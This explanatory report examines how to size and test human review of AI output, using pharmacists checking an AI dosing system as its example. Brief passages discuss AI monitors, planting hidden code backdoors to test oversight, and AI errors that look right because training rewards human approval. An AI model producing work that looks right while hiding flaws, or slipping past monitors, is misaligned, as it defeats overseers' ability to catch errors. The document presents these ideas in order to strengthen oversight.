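European law also scales oversight of high-risk AI systems to their risks, but without a matrix. Article 14 requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" (European Commission, *Article 14*, text consolidated on 27 July 2026). The provider can build these measures into the system or identify them for the organisation using it to implement.

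The provider must also enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. These duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could meet all of them without knowing how many errors the overseers catch. Awareness is a weak requirement, because flawed advice misled even physicians who had trained to use AI critically.

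Article 14 also doesn't define severity classes or list the measures commensurate with each class. The Commission has to issue guidelines on how to apply this part of the Act in practice, and those could supply both.

The Act sets an exact minimum number of human checkers only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Recital 73 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that a wrong match can have significant consequences for the person. It also allows the system's operator to be one of the checkers.

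How much protection a second reviewer adds depends on how independently the two reviewers judge. Suppose each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If they judge independently, the pair confirms 4%. With high dependence on the nuclear handbook's scale, the pair confirms 12%. Both pairs could satisfy the rule, depending on how strictly a court reads "separately". The rule also increases the number of correct matches rejected. If each reviewer rejects 5% of them, an independent pair rejects nearly 10%.

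The two-person rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these settings, a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the strictest requirement in Article 14 may not apply where a mistake would do the most damage.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It takes effect with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) exempts systems already on the market by then until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

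If the dosing system counts as a high-risk medical device, a private hospital that installed it in July 2028 might never have to meet Article 14. Even for newer devices, the Commission can limit requirements that overlap with existing product law, and CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* lists medical devices among the areas affected. The hospital should decide for itself how closely to check doses that could be lethal, rather than wait for a legal requirement.

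### One reader or two for a mammogram

The best evidence on varying the amount of human checking by risk comes from breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard or to screening in which an AI system first scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

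| | AI score decides | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. Slightly fewer cancers appeared between screenings. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that the new method was no worse, within a margin set in advance. In the terms used for the pharmacist, the share of cancers missed fell from about 26% to 20%. These figures cover the whole screening process, not one reader, and some of the missed cancers may not have been visible on the mammogram.

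Results from screening in the Copenhagen region support the same conclusion. After the region introduced AI scoring and had a single radiologist read low-scoring examinations, the number of readings fell by about a third. The share of women with a cancer found at screening rose from 0.70% to 0.82%, and false positives fell. This was a comparison of two periods, not a randomised trial, so other changes could have contributed.

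These results support putting checking effort where it is likely to find something, but they don't show that a second reader is useless or that less checking is safer. The Swedish radiologists also saw the AI system's score and its marks on suspicious areas, so the results can't separate the effect of that help from the effect of the new allocation of readers.

The score also measures likelihood, not severity, since missing a cancer is serious at any score. When the AI system gives a cancer a low score, the same error misleads the first reader and removes the second. A hospital that used an AI score to decide which doses get extra checking would face the same problem, so it should use the score only to add checks within a severity class.

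### Oversight modes and escalation for AI agents

Several recent proposals link the level of AI risk to a type of human oversight. Kandikatla and Radeljić, who also recommend assessing the effect on rights before deployment, use three types. A human in the loop decides on individual outputs, a human on the loop monitors the system and can intervene, and a human in command decides whether and how to use the system.

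*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, and an observer can only watch and press a stop button. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a developer can give a very capable agent little freedom. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, grades oversight by individual action. It advises organisations to set checkpoints where an agent needs human approval, such as before irreversible or high-stakes actions.

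Grading each action suits agents better than grading the whole system, because one agent may correct a spelling mistake and delete a database in the same hour. It also gives people fewer requests to read, which might keep them more alert. Anthropic's paid testers stopped about three times as large a share of dangerous commands early in a session as they did after 50 requests, but even early on they missed most of them.

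Escalation also adds a way to fail, because something has to recognise that an action is risky. If an agent escalates 90% of its dangerous actions and a person stops half of those, the PFD is 0.55, since nobody reviews the other 10%. An agent that misunderstands what a command does will probably also misjudge how dangerous it is. Fixed rules, such as always asking before deleting data, are less prone to this error, but they cover only the dangers that somebody thought of.

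### A place in the loop is not a detection rate

Critics of these schemes have a good case, because putting a person "in the loop" gives them a role in the process but doesn't guarantee how many errors they will catch. The physicians reviewing AI-drafted replies were in the loop, yet each flawed draft got past most of them. Their review would still have met the requirement in a risk matrix that calls only for a "human in the loop" when risk is high.

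Requiring approval prevents harm when nobody is there to check, but it can make things worse by leaving reviewers too little time for the riskiest proposals. The hospital's pharmacists spend a minute and a half on each of 100,000 proposals, or 2,500 hours a year. If they spent one minute on each of the 90,000 lower-risk proposals, the same hours would leave six minutes for each of the 10,000 involving high-risk drugs. A pharmacist checks every dose under both arrangements. The second is more likely to catch a lethal dose, but the hospital would have to measure how many more minor errors pharmacists missed.

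The objection is much weaker against schemes that grade the conditions of the task. Conditions can make a large difference, as the armband instruction did in the chemotherapy simulation, but an organisation can't tell which ones work by how strict they sound. Extra signatures and longer forms are easy to add as severity rises, but they may not make the check any more reliable.

The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure how effective oversight is. The severity of the harm is a sensible basis for choosing between them. A checklist may be enough if a missed error would cause nausea, but if it could kill, the grade should require measuring how often reviewers catch errors. The grade then supplements the numerical target rather than replacing it.

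### What a human performance standard contains

A performance standard is a written statement of what a barrier must do, by whom, how fast and how well. Engineers routinely write one for a fire pump or a shutdown valve. Britain's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF) wants the same for people. McLeod and Randle (2017), in *The CIEHF White Paper on Human Factors in Barrier Management*, list six things that the standard should specify:

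1. the threat and situation in which the person must act;
2. who is involved;
3. what competence they need;
4. how quickly they must act;
5. what counts as success;
6. what else must be true of the surrounding work for the barrier to function.

Their example is a crane driver who responds to an overload alarm. The driver must understand the alarm within one second and be able to stop the crane within three. Stopping should need no judgement, but working out how to lower the load safely will. The sixth element includes a rule that the driver never starts a lift if the alarm isn't working. A supervisor can use these details to check whether a particular driver on a particular crane meets the standard, which would be impossible with only "operator responds to alarm".

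CIEHF calls a control a "barrier" only if it could prevent the harm by itself and its parts are specific to the threat and independent of other protection. A control that helps but doesn't meet this standard is a "safeguard". Each barrier or safeguard needs an owner who can secure the staff and equipment it depends on. The owner is usually someone other than the person doing the task. In the hospital, it could be the chief pharmacist.

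In one of its recommendations, CIEHF says that every barrier is equally critical, and that an organisation unwilling to maintain one should stop calling it a barrier. This is mostly compatible with grading by severity, because severity can determine how demanding each standard is, and the organisation then has to maintain every standard it has set. A hospital that relaxed the antacid check could still fail if nobody did the relaxed version.

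McLeod and Randle are also sceptical about numbers. They describe a workshop on an alarm in family doctors' software that should warn of a danger in prescribing hormone replacement therapy. They consider it futile to estimate the alarm's probability of failure because so many things could defeat it, and they think the workshop was valuable for finding out what people were relying on. Their argument is fair for a barrier whose failure can have a long chain of organisational causes, but less convincing for a repeated task like approving doses, where the hospital can count how many known errors get through.

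The offshore industry has had this guidance for years and has made little use of it. In *Understanding and managing the non-technical elements of the major accident barrier model*, Bunn, Dunford and Marshall (2025) draw on their experience as human factors inspectors for Britain's Health and Safety Executive. They report that companies usually have standards for equipment but generally lack them for the tasks people must perform. Most companies' management systems don't explain how to design such a standard or check that people meet it. Norwegian inspection reports describe similar gaps, although Norway's rules explicitly name these human elements.

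The inspectors give no count of companies, so their finding is a professional judgement about an industry they know well. They conclude that a barrier element without a performance standard may be only a general safeguard. They recommend drawing on safety critical task analysis, in which staff break a task into steps and identify what could go wrong at each. Many offshore companies already do this analysis but keep it separate from their barrier management. If an industry with decades of practice and its own inspectors rarely writes these standards, organisations that have only recently started checking AI output are unlikely to have them.

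### Two standards for the pharmacist

The hospital could write one standard for drugs where an error may kill and another for drugs where the worst credible result is minor harm. The figures below are invented or come from the earlier calculations.

| Element | Potentially lethal error | Minor error |
|---|---|---|
| Threat and goal | The AI system proposes a dose of a listed high-risk drug that could kill this patient. Stop it before dispensing. | The AI system proposes a dose that could cause brief discomfort. Correct it before dispensing. |
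| Who | One pharmacist checks the dose. A second recalculates it from a newly measured weight and the laboratory's own kidney result. Either can reject it. | One pharmacist |
| Competence | Qualified pharmacists who have practised on the system's known errors and passed a test with planted errors in the past year | A qualified pharmacist with basic training on the system |
| Timing | Six minutes of pharmacists' time per proposal. For urgent doses, a decision within 15 minutes. | One minute per proposal, with a decision before the next medicine round |
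| Success | Miss at most 1 in 1,000 harmful errors and reject at most 5% of good doses | Miss at most 1 in 10 harmful errors and reject at most 1% of good doses |
| Surrounding work | Nobody approves a dose if the weight or kidney result is missing. The screen shows the severity class. Nobody sets targets for speed. | The pharmacist can pause the queue and can send any proposal for the stricter check. |

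The limits on delay and needless rejections exist because a pharmacist can also cause harm by being too cautious. In the hazard analysis method Mutuel describes, it can be unsafe to take an action, to fail to take it, or to take it at the wrong time. Approving an overdose is dangerous, but a patient could also die waiting for an antibiotic.

The success row is demanding in both columns. Under the signal detection formulas, the pharmacists would need a sensitivity of about 4.7 to meet the two limits for lethal errors and about 3.6 for minor ones. Participants in the heart-sound experiment had sensitivities between 1 and 1.5. The hospital could make the minor standard more realistic by allowing pharmacists to reject 5% of good doses. This would lower the sensitivity they need to about 2.9, but increase needless rejections from 900 to about 4,500 a year.

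The hospital can't relax the lethal standard in the same way, because the limit of 1 in 1,000 comes from the number of deaths it is prepared to accept. Setting that limit doesn't mean the pharmacists meet it. Unless the hospital can show that they do, their check on lethal doses is a safeguard in CIEHF's sense, and the hospital needs something else as the barrier.

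## Showing that the requirement is met

The hospital's required PFD for lethal doses is 0.001, which means its pharmacists may miss no more than one in 1,000. An estimated PFD is a prediction of how often they will miss one. A demonstrated PFD is the highest miss rate still plausible after someone has tested them and counted their misses.

All three are easy to mix up because people write them as the same kind of number. In a safety report, "pharmacist review, PFD 0.1" could be a target, an estimate or a test result. So far the hospital has two estimates (0.014 and 0.13) from a formula meant for alarms, and no demonstrated value.

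### Four ways to support a figure

Bridges and colleagues describe four methods of validating a PFD. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Method | Basis for the figure | Example for the pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | Experienced people consider it credible | Senior pharmacists agree that colleagues would catch nine in ten lethal doses |
| Generic data | Results from other places | Miss rates from published experiments |
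| Prediction | A calculation from working conditions | A SPAR-H estimate |
| Site data | The organisation's own tests and records | Misses counted among known errors in this pharmacy |

A site that claims more reliability should use a stronger method to support the claim. A stronger method can also overturn the result of a weaker one. In one example, engineers assume that a level sensor fails once in ten years, but the manufacturer then calculates one failure in six years, which may invalidate the risk analysis.

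Reports of near misses can supply site data if staff file enough of them, probably more than 15 for every accident. A hospital would struggle to use these reports, because a pharmacist who misses a lethal dose doesn't know there is anything to report. Bridges and colleagues prefer direct tests, such as drills. Their calculation takes about 15 minutes per alarm, roughly as long as a drill, and they think the drill is probably the better use of the time.

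### The alarm drills

Three chemical companies in the United States, Canada and Malaysia ran such drills. *LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) gives the fullest account. A supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card that named an alarm and the time allowed. The operator had to carry out the response, which usually meant going out into the plant. The drills took place on all shifts, mostly with little warning.

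Operators passed all 98 drills, which covered 12 tasks. Their average times ranged from 2.2 to 7 minutes, with limits of 10 to 30 minutes. Staff saw the drills as a burden at first but came to like them, partly because the people watching also learned what to do.

The drills left out detection, which is most of a pharmacist's task, and staff suggested using simulators to include it. They also wanted more surprise and stress, as in the film *Crimson Tide*, where a submarine captain orders a missile drill at the end of a minor crisis.

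### What a run without misses proves

The companies recorded an average PFD of 0 for each task, but a short run without failures is weak evidence of reliability. An operator who failed one time in five would pass five drills in a row about a third of the time.

A person with a given PFD has a (1 − PFD)ⁿ chance of getting through n independent tests without a miss. To support a claimed PFD at 95% confidence, the run of tests must be long enough that someone whose PFD is just above the claimed value would have at most a 5% chance of completing it without a miss.

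(1 − PFD)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − PFD)

| PFD to support | Tests needed with no misses | Tests needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The number of tests a check must pass without a failure to show that it meets a required PFD is about 3 divided by that PFD. Similarly, after a run with no failures, the highest plausible PFD is about 3 divided by the number of tests.

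| Drills without a miss | Upper limit on the PFD |
|---|---|
| 5 (one task at the Canadian plant) | 0.45 |
| 10 (one task at the Malaysian plant) | 0.26 |
| 18 (all drills at the American plant) | 0.15 |
| 20 (all drills at the Canadian plant) | 0.14 |
| 60 (all drills at the Malaysian plant) | 0.05 |
| 98 (all three plants) | 0.03 |

No single task had enough drills to support the usual credit of 0.1. The Malaysian plant's 60 drills support it only if its six tasks are similar enough to pool. If the analyst also doubles the probability of failure on demand to allow for stress, the pooled drills barely support it.

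Pooling is justified if the people and tasks are similar enough to share one failure rate. All three companies thought their people and tasks were, because operators responded in the same way to different alarms. A shared rate is plausible for opening and closing valves, but drills with no failures can't confirm it. Even if one task had a PFD of 0.3, operators would pass all five drills on it about one time in six.

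Bridges and Clark want a team that includes operators to decide which tasks belong together. The grouping greatly affects how long testing takes. In their example, 20 operators and 130 alarms make 2,600 combinations, and testing them all would take about 22 hours per operator per year. If all the alarms are alike, 131 randomly chosen tests are enough, which takes about an hour per operator. Eight failures would then invalidate the credit for every alarm. If the alarms fall into ten groups, each group needs 91 tests, and the time rises to about six hours per operator.

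Nuclear plants spend far more time on such testing. According to Bridges and Clark, US rules require every power plant operator to take a yearly test on abnormal procedures. One plant sets aside 60 hours a year for each operator to demonstrate responses to critical alarms. Operators under this system have a PFD of 0.1 or lower. A hospital that claims a PFD of 0.001 for a pharmacist it has never tested is claiming much higher reliability with less evidence.

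### Planted threats at airports

Airports can test how well screeners detect threats during normal work. Threat image projection inserts prerecorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. When a screener suspects a threat, they press a button, and the system immediately shows whether it inserted one. If it did, the screener examines the image again with the false threat removed, in case the bag also contains a real one.

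In *Threat Image Projection*, the US Transportation Security Administration said its system of planted threats was meant to test officers every day and keep them "focused and attentive". Under EU rules, screeners who find too few planted threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. The system planted a threat in 2.9% of bags. Screeners who found more planted threats also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security, so results on planted images are relevant to the real task.

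Planted images also make screeners look more reliable than they are. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a PFD of 0.21, but about 90% of the planted images in the later years of the study. Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that a screener who detects 90% of planted images would stop 90% of real threats.

One possible reason is that some planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images, and about a third looked artificial or showed an unlikely scene. For example, a bomb might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it.

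However, the effect on scores seems to be small. The same researchers tested 83 other screeners on these images in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025). They estimated that the miss rate at the airport would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7% if none of the threats had been oddly aligned with the other items. Most of the gap in the covert tests probably has other causes, such as how well the testers hid the items.

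### Planting errors in the pharmacist's queue

The hospital could plant lethal proposals among the real ones and count how many its pharmacists approve. Few organisations seem to have tried a test like this on AI output. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes one for AI developers whose AI monitors do most of the reviewing and pass suspicious cases to people. Testers would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and measure the share that neither the monitors nor the people caught. The paper reports that nobody has yet published such a test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

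The hospital should choose someone to write the errors for the test other than the pharmacists who will take it or the supplier that sold the dosing system. Similarly, an outside contractor creates and manages the threat images for cabin baggage in Britain, according to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

An outsider might still write errors unlike the ones the AI makes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems are likely to make different mistakes from people, and that training on human approval favours work that looks right, so the remaining errors will be ones that people tend not to spot. The paper is about AI-generated research, but the concern applies to doses too. A pharmacist who invents 300 overdoses will choose ones that occur to pharmacists, and these may not include the kinds an AI would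 produce.

The best source of errors for the test is the dosing system's own record. The hospital already needs somebody to measure the AI error rate by examining a sample of approved proposals, and any errors found can go into the test. Since real lethal errors are rare, the hospital will also have to make some by feeding the system bad data and keeping the dangerous doses that result. *Counting the Bandages* describes a test of an AI reviewer in which the planted errors included out-of-date figures, another company's figures and transposed digits. The equivalents for dosing are last month's kidney result, another patient's weight and 51 mg in place of 15 mg.

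Some of the errors should be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI reviewers. Together, the reviewers caught 93, and the seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. People may not share this weakness, but a test with only wrong numbers wouldn't show whether they do. The hospital should include proposals that leave out a necessary warning or a limit on the number of doses.

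### Keeping the test from hurting anyone

Testing pharmacists with planted lethal doses could itself kill patients. Suppose the hospital planted 300 a year in real patients' prescriptions and the pharmacists approved 30 of them. If nothing stopped those 30 doses, three patients a year would die. To keep expected deaths from testing below 0.0001 a year, a tenth of the total the hospital accepts from lethal dosing errors, the software that blocks planted doses would have to fail less than once in 30,000 times.

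It would be much safer to invent the patients. The hospital could copy records from people it has discharged, change the identifying details and add them to the queue. If the blocking software failed, the pharmacy might prepare a drug, but no patient would receive it. Pharmacists who know the wards might realise that a patient was invented, so the hospital would have to give each invented patient a plausible ward and a prescriber who knows what to say if a pharmacist calls.

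The hospital should tell pharmacists that some of the proposals are tests, as the airport did with its screeners, and reveal each one straight after the decision. But Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it planted nothing. A pharmacist who rejected a dose and learned that it wasn't a test might similarly conclude that the dose was fine. When a proposal is real, the message should therefore state that it still needs to be resolved.

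The airport results also suggest caution about judging individuals. Each screener had to see between 93 and 189 planted images in half a year before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners rather than chance. Researchers recommend at least 80% when a score affects somebody's job, and reaching that level took 214 images on average. With 300 planted errors a year, each of the hospital's five pharmacists would see only 60, which is enough for giving feedback but too few to justify discipline.

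### How many errors to plant

Suppose all the lethal errors fall among the 10,000 proposals a year for high-risk drugs, so the hospital plants its test errors there. The table shows how long the pharmacists as a group would need to complete a clean run.

| Planted lethal errors per year | Share of the high-risk queue | Time to support 0.1 | Time to support 0.01 | Time to support 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
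| None, counting the 10 real ones | 0.1% | 3 years | 30 years | 300 years |
| 30 | 0.3% | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years |
| 300 | 2.9% | 5 weeks | 1 year | 10 years |
| 3,000 | 23% | 4 days | 5 weeks | 1 year |

The row for 300 matches the airport's planting rate. At six minutes each, these tests would take pharmacists 30 hours a year and cost $2,250. Planting 3,000 would take 300 hours and cost $22,500, which is affordable, but almost a quarter of the high-risk proposals would then be fake.

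A serious objection to using the results as evidence about ordinary work is that planted errors lead reviewers to expect more errors, and people miss fewer when they expect more. With 300 planted errors, a pharmacist would see about 30 times as many lethal proposals as usual. Suppose the pharmacist had a sensitivity of 3 and missed 10% of them during the test. By the signal detection formula used earlier, the best threshold without planted errors would be so much higher that the pharmacist would miss about 45%. Real pharmacists probably wouldn't fully adjust their thresholds, but a two-week test once a year could still make them look far better than they are.

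The objection is much weaker if the hospital keeps planting errors indefinitely. The raised expectation then applies to real errors too, and the test measures the pharmacists under their normal working conditions. Planting errors may even help them catch more of the real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes four experiments in which students searched for rare letters on a screen. Adding displays with known targets helped them find more of the other targets. In the fourth experiment, the students found 79% of the letters that resembled most of the added targets, up from 70%.

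That benefit depends on what the testers plant. When all the added targets were one letter, students got no better at finding the other letter. A hospital that planted only tenfold overdoses might make its pharmacists better at catching those but no better at catching a missed drug interaction. The overall score would then improve even though the risk from missed interactions stayed the same.

Planting can also make people reject too much. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, had students search for simulated tumours, which appeared in 4% of images. Adding images with known tumours raised that share to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, a single reader with the extra images found more tumours than the standard two readers without them, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%. The students knew the purpose of the extra images, as pharmacists would.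 Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. The hospital should therefore count rejected good doses as well as missed lethal doses, and start nearer to 3% than to 23%.

### When to test again

A demonstrated PFD applies to the conditions of the test. The hospital should test again when any of these changes:

- the AI model, its settings or the data it receives;
- the kinds of patients or drugs it handles;
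- the screen, the procedure or the time allowed per proposal;
- the pharmacists, or the number on a shift.

The check should also be retested if a real lethal dose gets past it or if the number of corrections suddenly falls. Corrections could fall because the AI system has improved or because the pharmacists have stopped looking for errors, and a test with planted errors can show which. Even if nothing changes, yearly testing seems a sensible minimum, given the practice in nuclear plants.

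The planted errors need replacing. The airport changed at least 10% of its images each year, but scores still rose, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had come to recognise the images. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%. This makes sense for telling good screeners from poor ones, but a hospital that wants to know its miss rate should replace each familiar error with a new one of similar difficulty. Removing only the easy errors would make its pharmacists look worse than they are.

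Model updates cause the most trouble because they can change which errors the system makes. Pharmacists who reliably caught the old errors may not catch the new ones. If the supplier updates the model every three months and the hospital plants 300 errors a year, each version gets 75 tests. Even if the pharmacists miss none, those tests support a PFD of only about 0.04. Supporting 0.001 for each version would require almost 12,000 planted errors a year, more than the number of real proposals for high-risk drugs.

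The hospital could reuse some of the old results if a sample of the new version's proposals showed the same kinds of error as before. It could also plant 29 errors in the first days after each update. Catching all 29 wouldn't be enough to establish the old figure, but a pharmacist whose PFD had risen to 0.1 or more would very probably miss at least one.

### Why strict requirements are the hardest to demonstrate

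Making the requirement ten times stricter takes ten times as many tests, and good pharmacists can still fail. A pharmacist whose PFD was exactly 0.001 would have only a 5% chance of completing 2,995 tests without a miss. Even a pharmacist ten times better than required would miss at least one about a quarter of the time. If one miss were allowed, fewer good pharmacists would fail, but the test would need 4,742 planted errors instead of 2,995.

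A stricter requirement also needs planted errors that represent the real ones far more closely. Suppose one real lethal error in 100 is of a kind that nobody thought to plant and that pharmacists never notice. The true PFD is then at least 0.01, however many planted errors they catch. This hardly matters for a requirement of 0.1, but it makes a requirement of 0.001 impossible to meet, and the test would not reveal the problem.

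If the hospital split the requirement among three barriers with a PFD of 0.1 each, it could support those figures with 29 clean tests of each barrier, or 87 in total. But those tests would not show that the barriers fail independently, which the combined figure of 0.001 depends on. To demonstrate 0.001 directly, the hospital would have to send 2,995 planted errors through all three barriers together and find that none got past the last one.

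Showing that a requirement isn't met is much quicker. If the pharmacists' PFD were 0.001, they would miss two or more of the first 29 planted errors in only about one in 2,500 tests. The reviewers in the experiments on AI errors missed at least a third of them, and at that rate the pharmacists would probably miss at least two of the first ten. The hospital should therefore begin with a short test, which would take about three hours of pharmacists' time and could show that the requirement isn't met before anyone plans a long test.

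If the pharmacists caught all 299 planted errors, the hospital could lower its assumed PFD from 1 to 0.01, provided that the planted errors were realistic and the planting continued. Its estimate of deaths from lethal proposals would then fall from one a year to 0.01 a year, still ten times the rate it is prepared to accept.

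## When no person can meet the requirement

The hospital in the running example needs pharmacists who miss at most one lethal dose in 1,000, a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.001. Process safety analysts usually credit a person with a PFD no lower than 0.1. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists have caught 29 planted errors in a row, which is enough to support that figure. The hospital should still expect 0.1 deaths a year, a hundred times what it is prepared to accept. Asking the pharmacists to be more careful won't reduce their miss rate a hundredfold.

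### Closing a hundredfold gap

Safety professionals rank protective measures by the hierarchy of controls, a five-level list that the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health promotes. Measures at the top remove the hazard, and those near the bottom depend on how people behave. A pharmacist's check, like rules and training, is an administrative control, the second level from the bottom.

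The table shows what one measure at each level would have to achieve to close the gap alone. In every row except the one for administrative controls, the pharmacists still miss one lethal dose in ten.

| Level | Measure for the dosing system | What it would have to achieve alone |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using the AI for high-risk drugs | Doctors choose a lethal dose at most once in 100,000 high-risk prescriptions |
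| Substitution | Use a more accurate model | At most one lethal proposal in 100,000 high-risk prescriptions |
| Engineering controls | Block dangerous doses automatically | Stop 99 in 100 lethal proposals |
| Administrative controls | Give pharmacists fewer cases and more time | A PFD of 0.001 instead of 0.1 |
| Protective equipment | Monitor the patient and keep an antidote ready (the nearest equivalent) | One death per 1,000 lethal doses given, instead of one in ten |

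Withdrawing the AI system from high-risk drugs removes its errors, but doctors must then work out those doses themselves, and they can make errors too. The system proposes a lethal dose for one in 1,000 high-risk prescriptions. If doctors working alone did so for one in 500, withdrawal would double the number of lethal doses reaching the pharmacist. The hospital should therefore compare the two rates before withdrawing the system. Withdrawal makes most sense where doctors propose fewer lethal doses than the system does, or where nobody knows the system's error rate, as with the first patients in a new neonatal unit.

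A more accurate model might make the pharmacists less reliable, because people miss more of what they rarely see. By the signal detection formula used earlier, a pharmacist with a sensitivity of 3 who fully adjusted to errors a hundred times rarer would miss 60% of them instead of 10%. With this effect included, the model would have to make about 830 times fewer lethal errors to cut deaths to 0.001 a year, and the pharmacist would stop only one in six of those that remained. Planting test errors all year should prevent much of this decline.

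A hard dose cap is software that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum, regardless of who has approved it. Fatigue doesn't affect it, and the hospital could run 3,000 test doses through it in an afternoon. Planting 3,000 errors in the pharmacists' queue would take ten years at 300 a year.

But a cap stops only some kinds of error. It would catch most errors from misread units, since those doses tend to be far too high. It would miss a dose that is normal for an adult but lethal for a child, and an interaction between two drugs at ordinary doses. The hospital would need a separate limit for each cause of error listed earlier.

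| Cause | Lethal proposals per year | Engineered limit | Left if the limit stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | 4 | Ward scales send the weight directly, and the software blocks the dose if the record disagrees | 0.04 |
| Misread units | 3 | Hard dose cap | 0.03 |
| Missed interactions | 3 | Block on listed combinations of drugs | 0.03 |
| Total | 10 | | 0.1 |

These three limits would close the gap exactly. If the list of drug combinations were incomplete and stopped only 90% of the interactions, the hospital could expect 0.0037 deaths a year, nearly four times its limit. The pharmacists may also miss more than one in ten of the errors that remain, because the software will have removed the most obvious ones.

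Hard limits can hurt patients too. A patient who has taken opioids for years may need a dose that would kill someone else. If the hospital lets doctors override the limit, the override is another human check, and the hospital has to ask how often doctors would use it wrongly. HFES recommends a safe fallback state for AI in high-consequence systems. For the dosing system, that could mean showing no dose when the weight is missing or two records conflict, so that nobody can approve a bad number with one click.

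Delay helps only if somebody learns something in the meantime. Holding a dose for an hour is useful if a new kidney result arrives, but not if the prescription just sits in a queue. Monitoring after the dose can be more effective. A credit of 0.1 is reasonable for a sensor that alerts the nurse when an opioid patient's breathing slows, as long as the one-in-ten chance of death doesn't already account for such rescues. The equivalent for an AI agent that deletes files is keeping every deleted file for 30 days.

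Giving pharmacists more time is expensive for what it achieves. The nuclear handbook's figures for control rooms suggest that a diagnosis takes 40 minutes to be right 99% of the time. Spending that long on each of the 10,000 high-risk proposals would cost the hospital about $500,000 a year. Even if the handbook's figures applied to dosing, which is doubtful, the pharmacists would still miss ten times as many lethal doses as the requirement allows.

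Combining several moderate improvements is much easier. Suppose a better model halves the lethal proposals to five a year, engineered limits stop 90% of those, the pharmacists miss 10% of the rest, and monitoring saves 90% of the patients who would otherwise die. If these measures fail independently, the hospital could expect 0.0005 deaths a year, half its limit. Without the pharmacists it could expect 0.005, so their check still matters, but it no longer needs to be nearly perfect.

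If the hospital can't meet the target, switching the system off could still be a mistake. Suppose doctors' own dosing errors used to kill one patient every two years. The AI system and the pharmacists together, at 0.1 deaths a year, would be saving lives while missing the target by a factor of 100. The hospital should then say openly that its death rate is above the target and ask whoever set the target to agree to a deadline for improvement. It shouldn't claim to meet the target by crediting the pharmacists with a PFD of 0.001.

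### Controllability in car safety

Carmakers have a rule for how much they may rely on a person when electronics fail. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers rate each hazardous event by how badly it could injure somebody (severity), how often people are in a situation where the fault would matter (exposure), and how likely the driver or others on the road are to avoid the harm by reacting in time (controllability). Together, the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, where D is the strictest.

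| Controllability class | People who can avoid the harm | Equivalent PFD | Typical example | Level if the harm could be fatal and exposure is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nearly everyone | Close to 0 | The radio suddenly gets louder | None |
| C1 | 99% or more | Up to 0.01 | The seat moves while the car is travelling | B |
| C2 | 90% to under 99% | Over 0.01, up to 0.1 | Anti-lock brakes fail in an emergency stop | C |
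| C3 | Under 90% | Over 0.1 | The brakes fail | D |

ISO 26262 requires more reliable electronics when fewer drivers can avoid the harm, but it relaxes the requirement only modestly when almost all drivers can. If 99% of drivers can avoid a crash, layers of protection analysis would allow the electronics to fail 100 times as often. The ISO 26262 target for dangerous random hardware failures rises only tenfold, from 10⁻⁸ an hour at level D to 10⁻⁷ at level B.

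Carmakers can test controllability with ordinary drivers. Under the standard's guidance, if all 20 drivers in a test cope, that is evidence, at 95% confidence, that at least 85% of drivers would. A rate of 85% is still in class C3. The statistical reasoning is the same as for planted errors.

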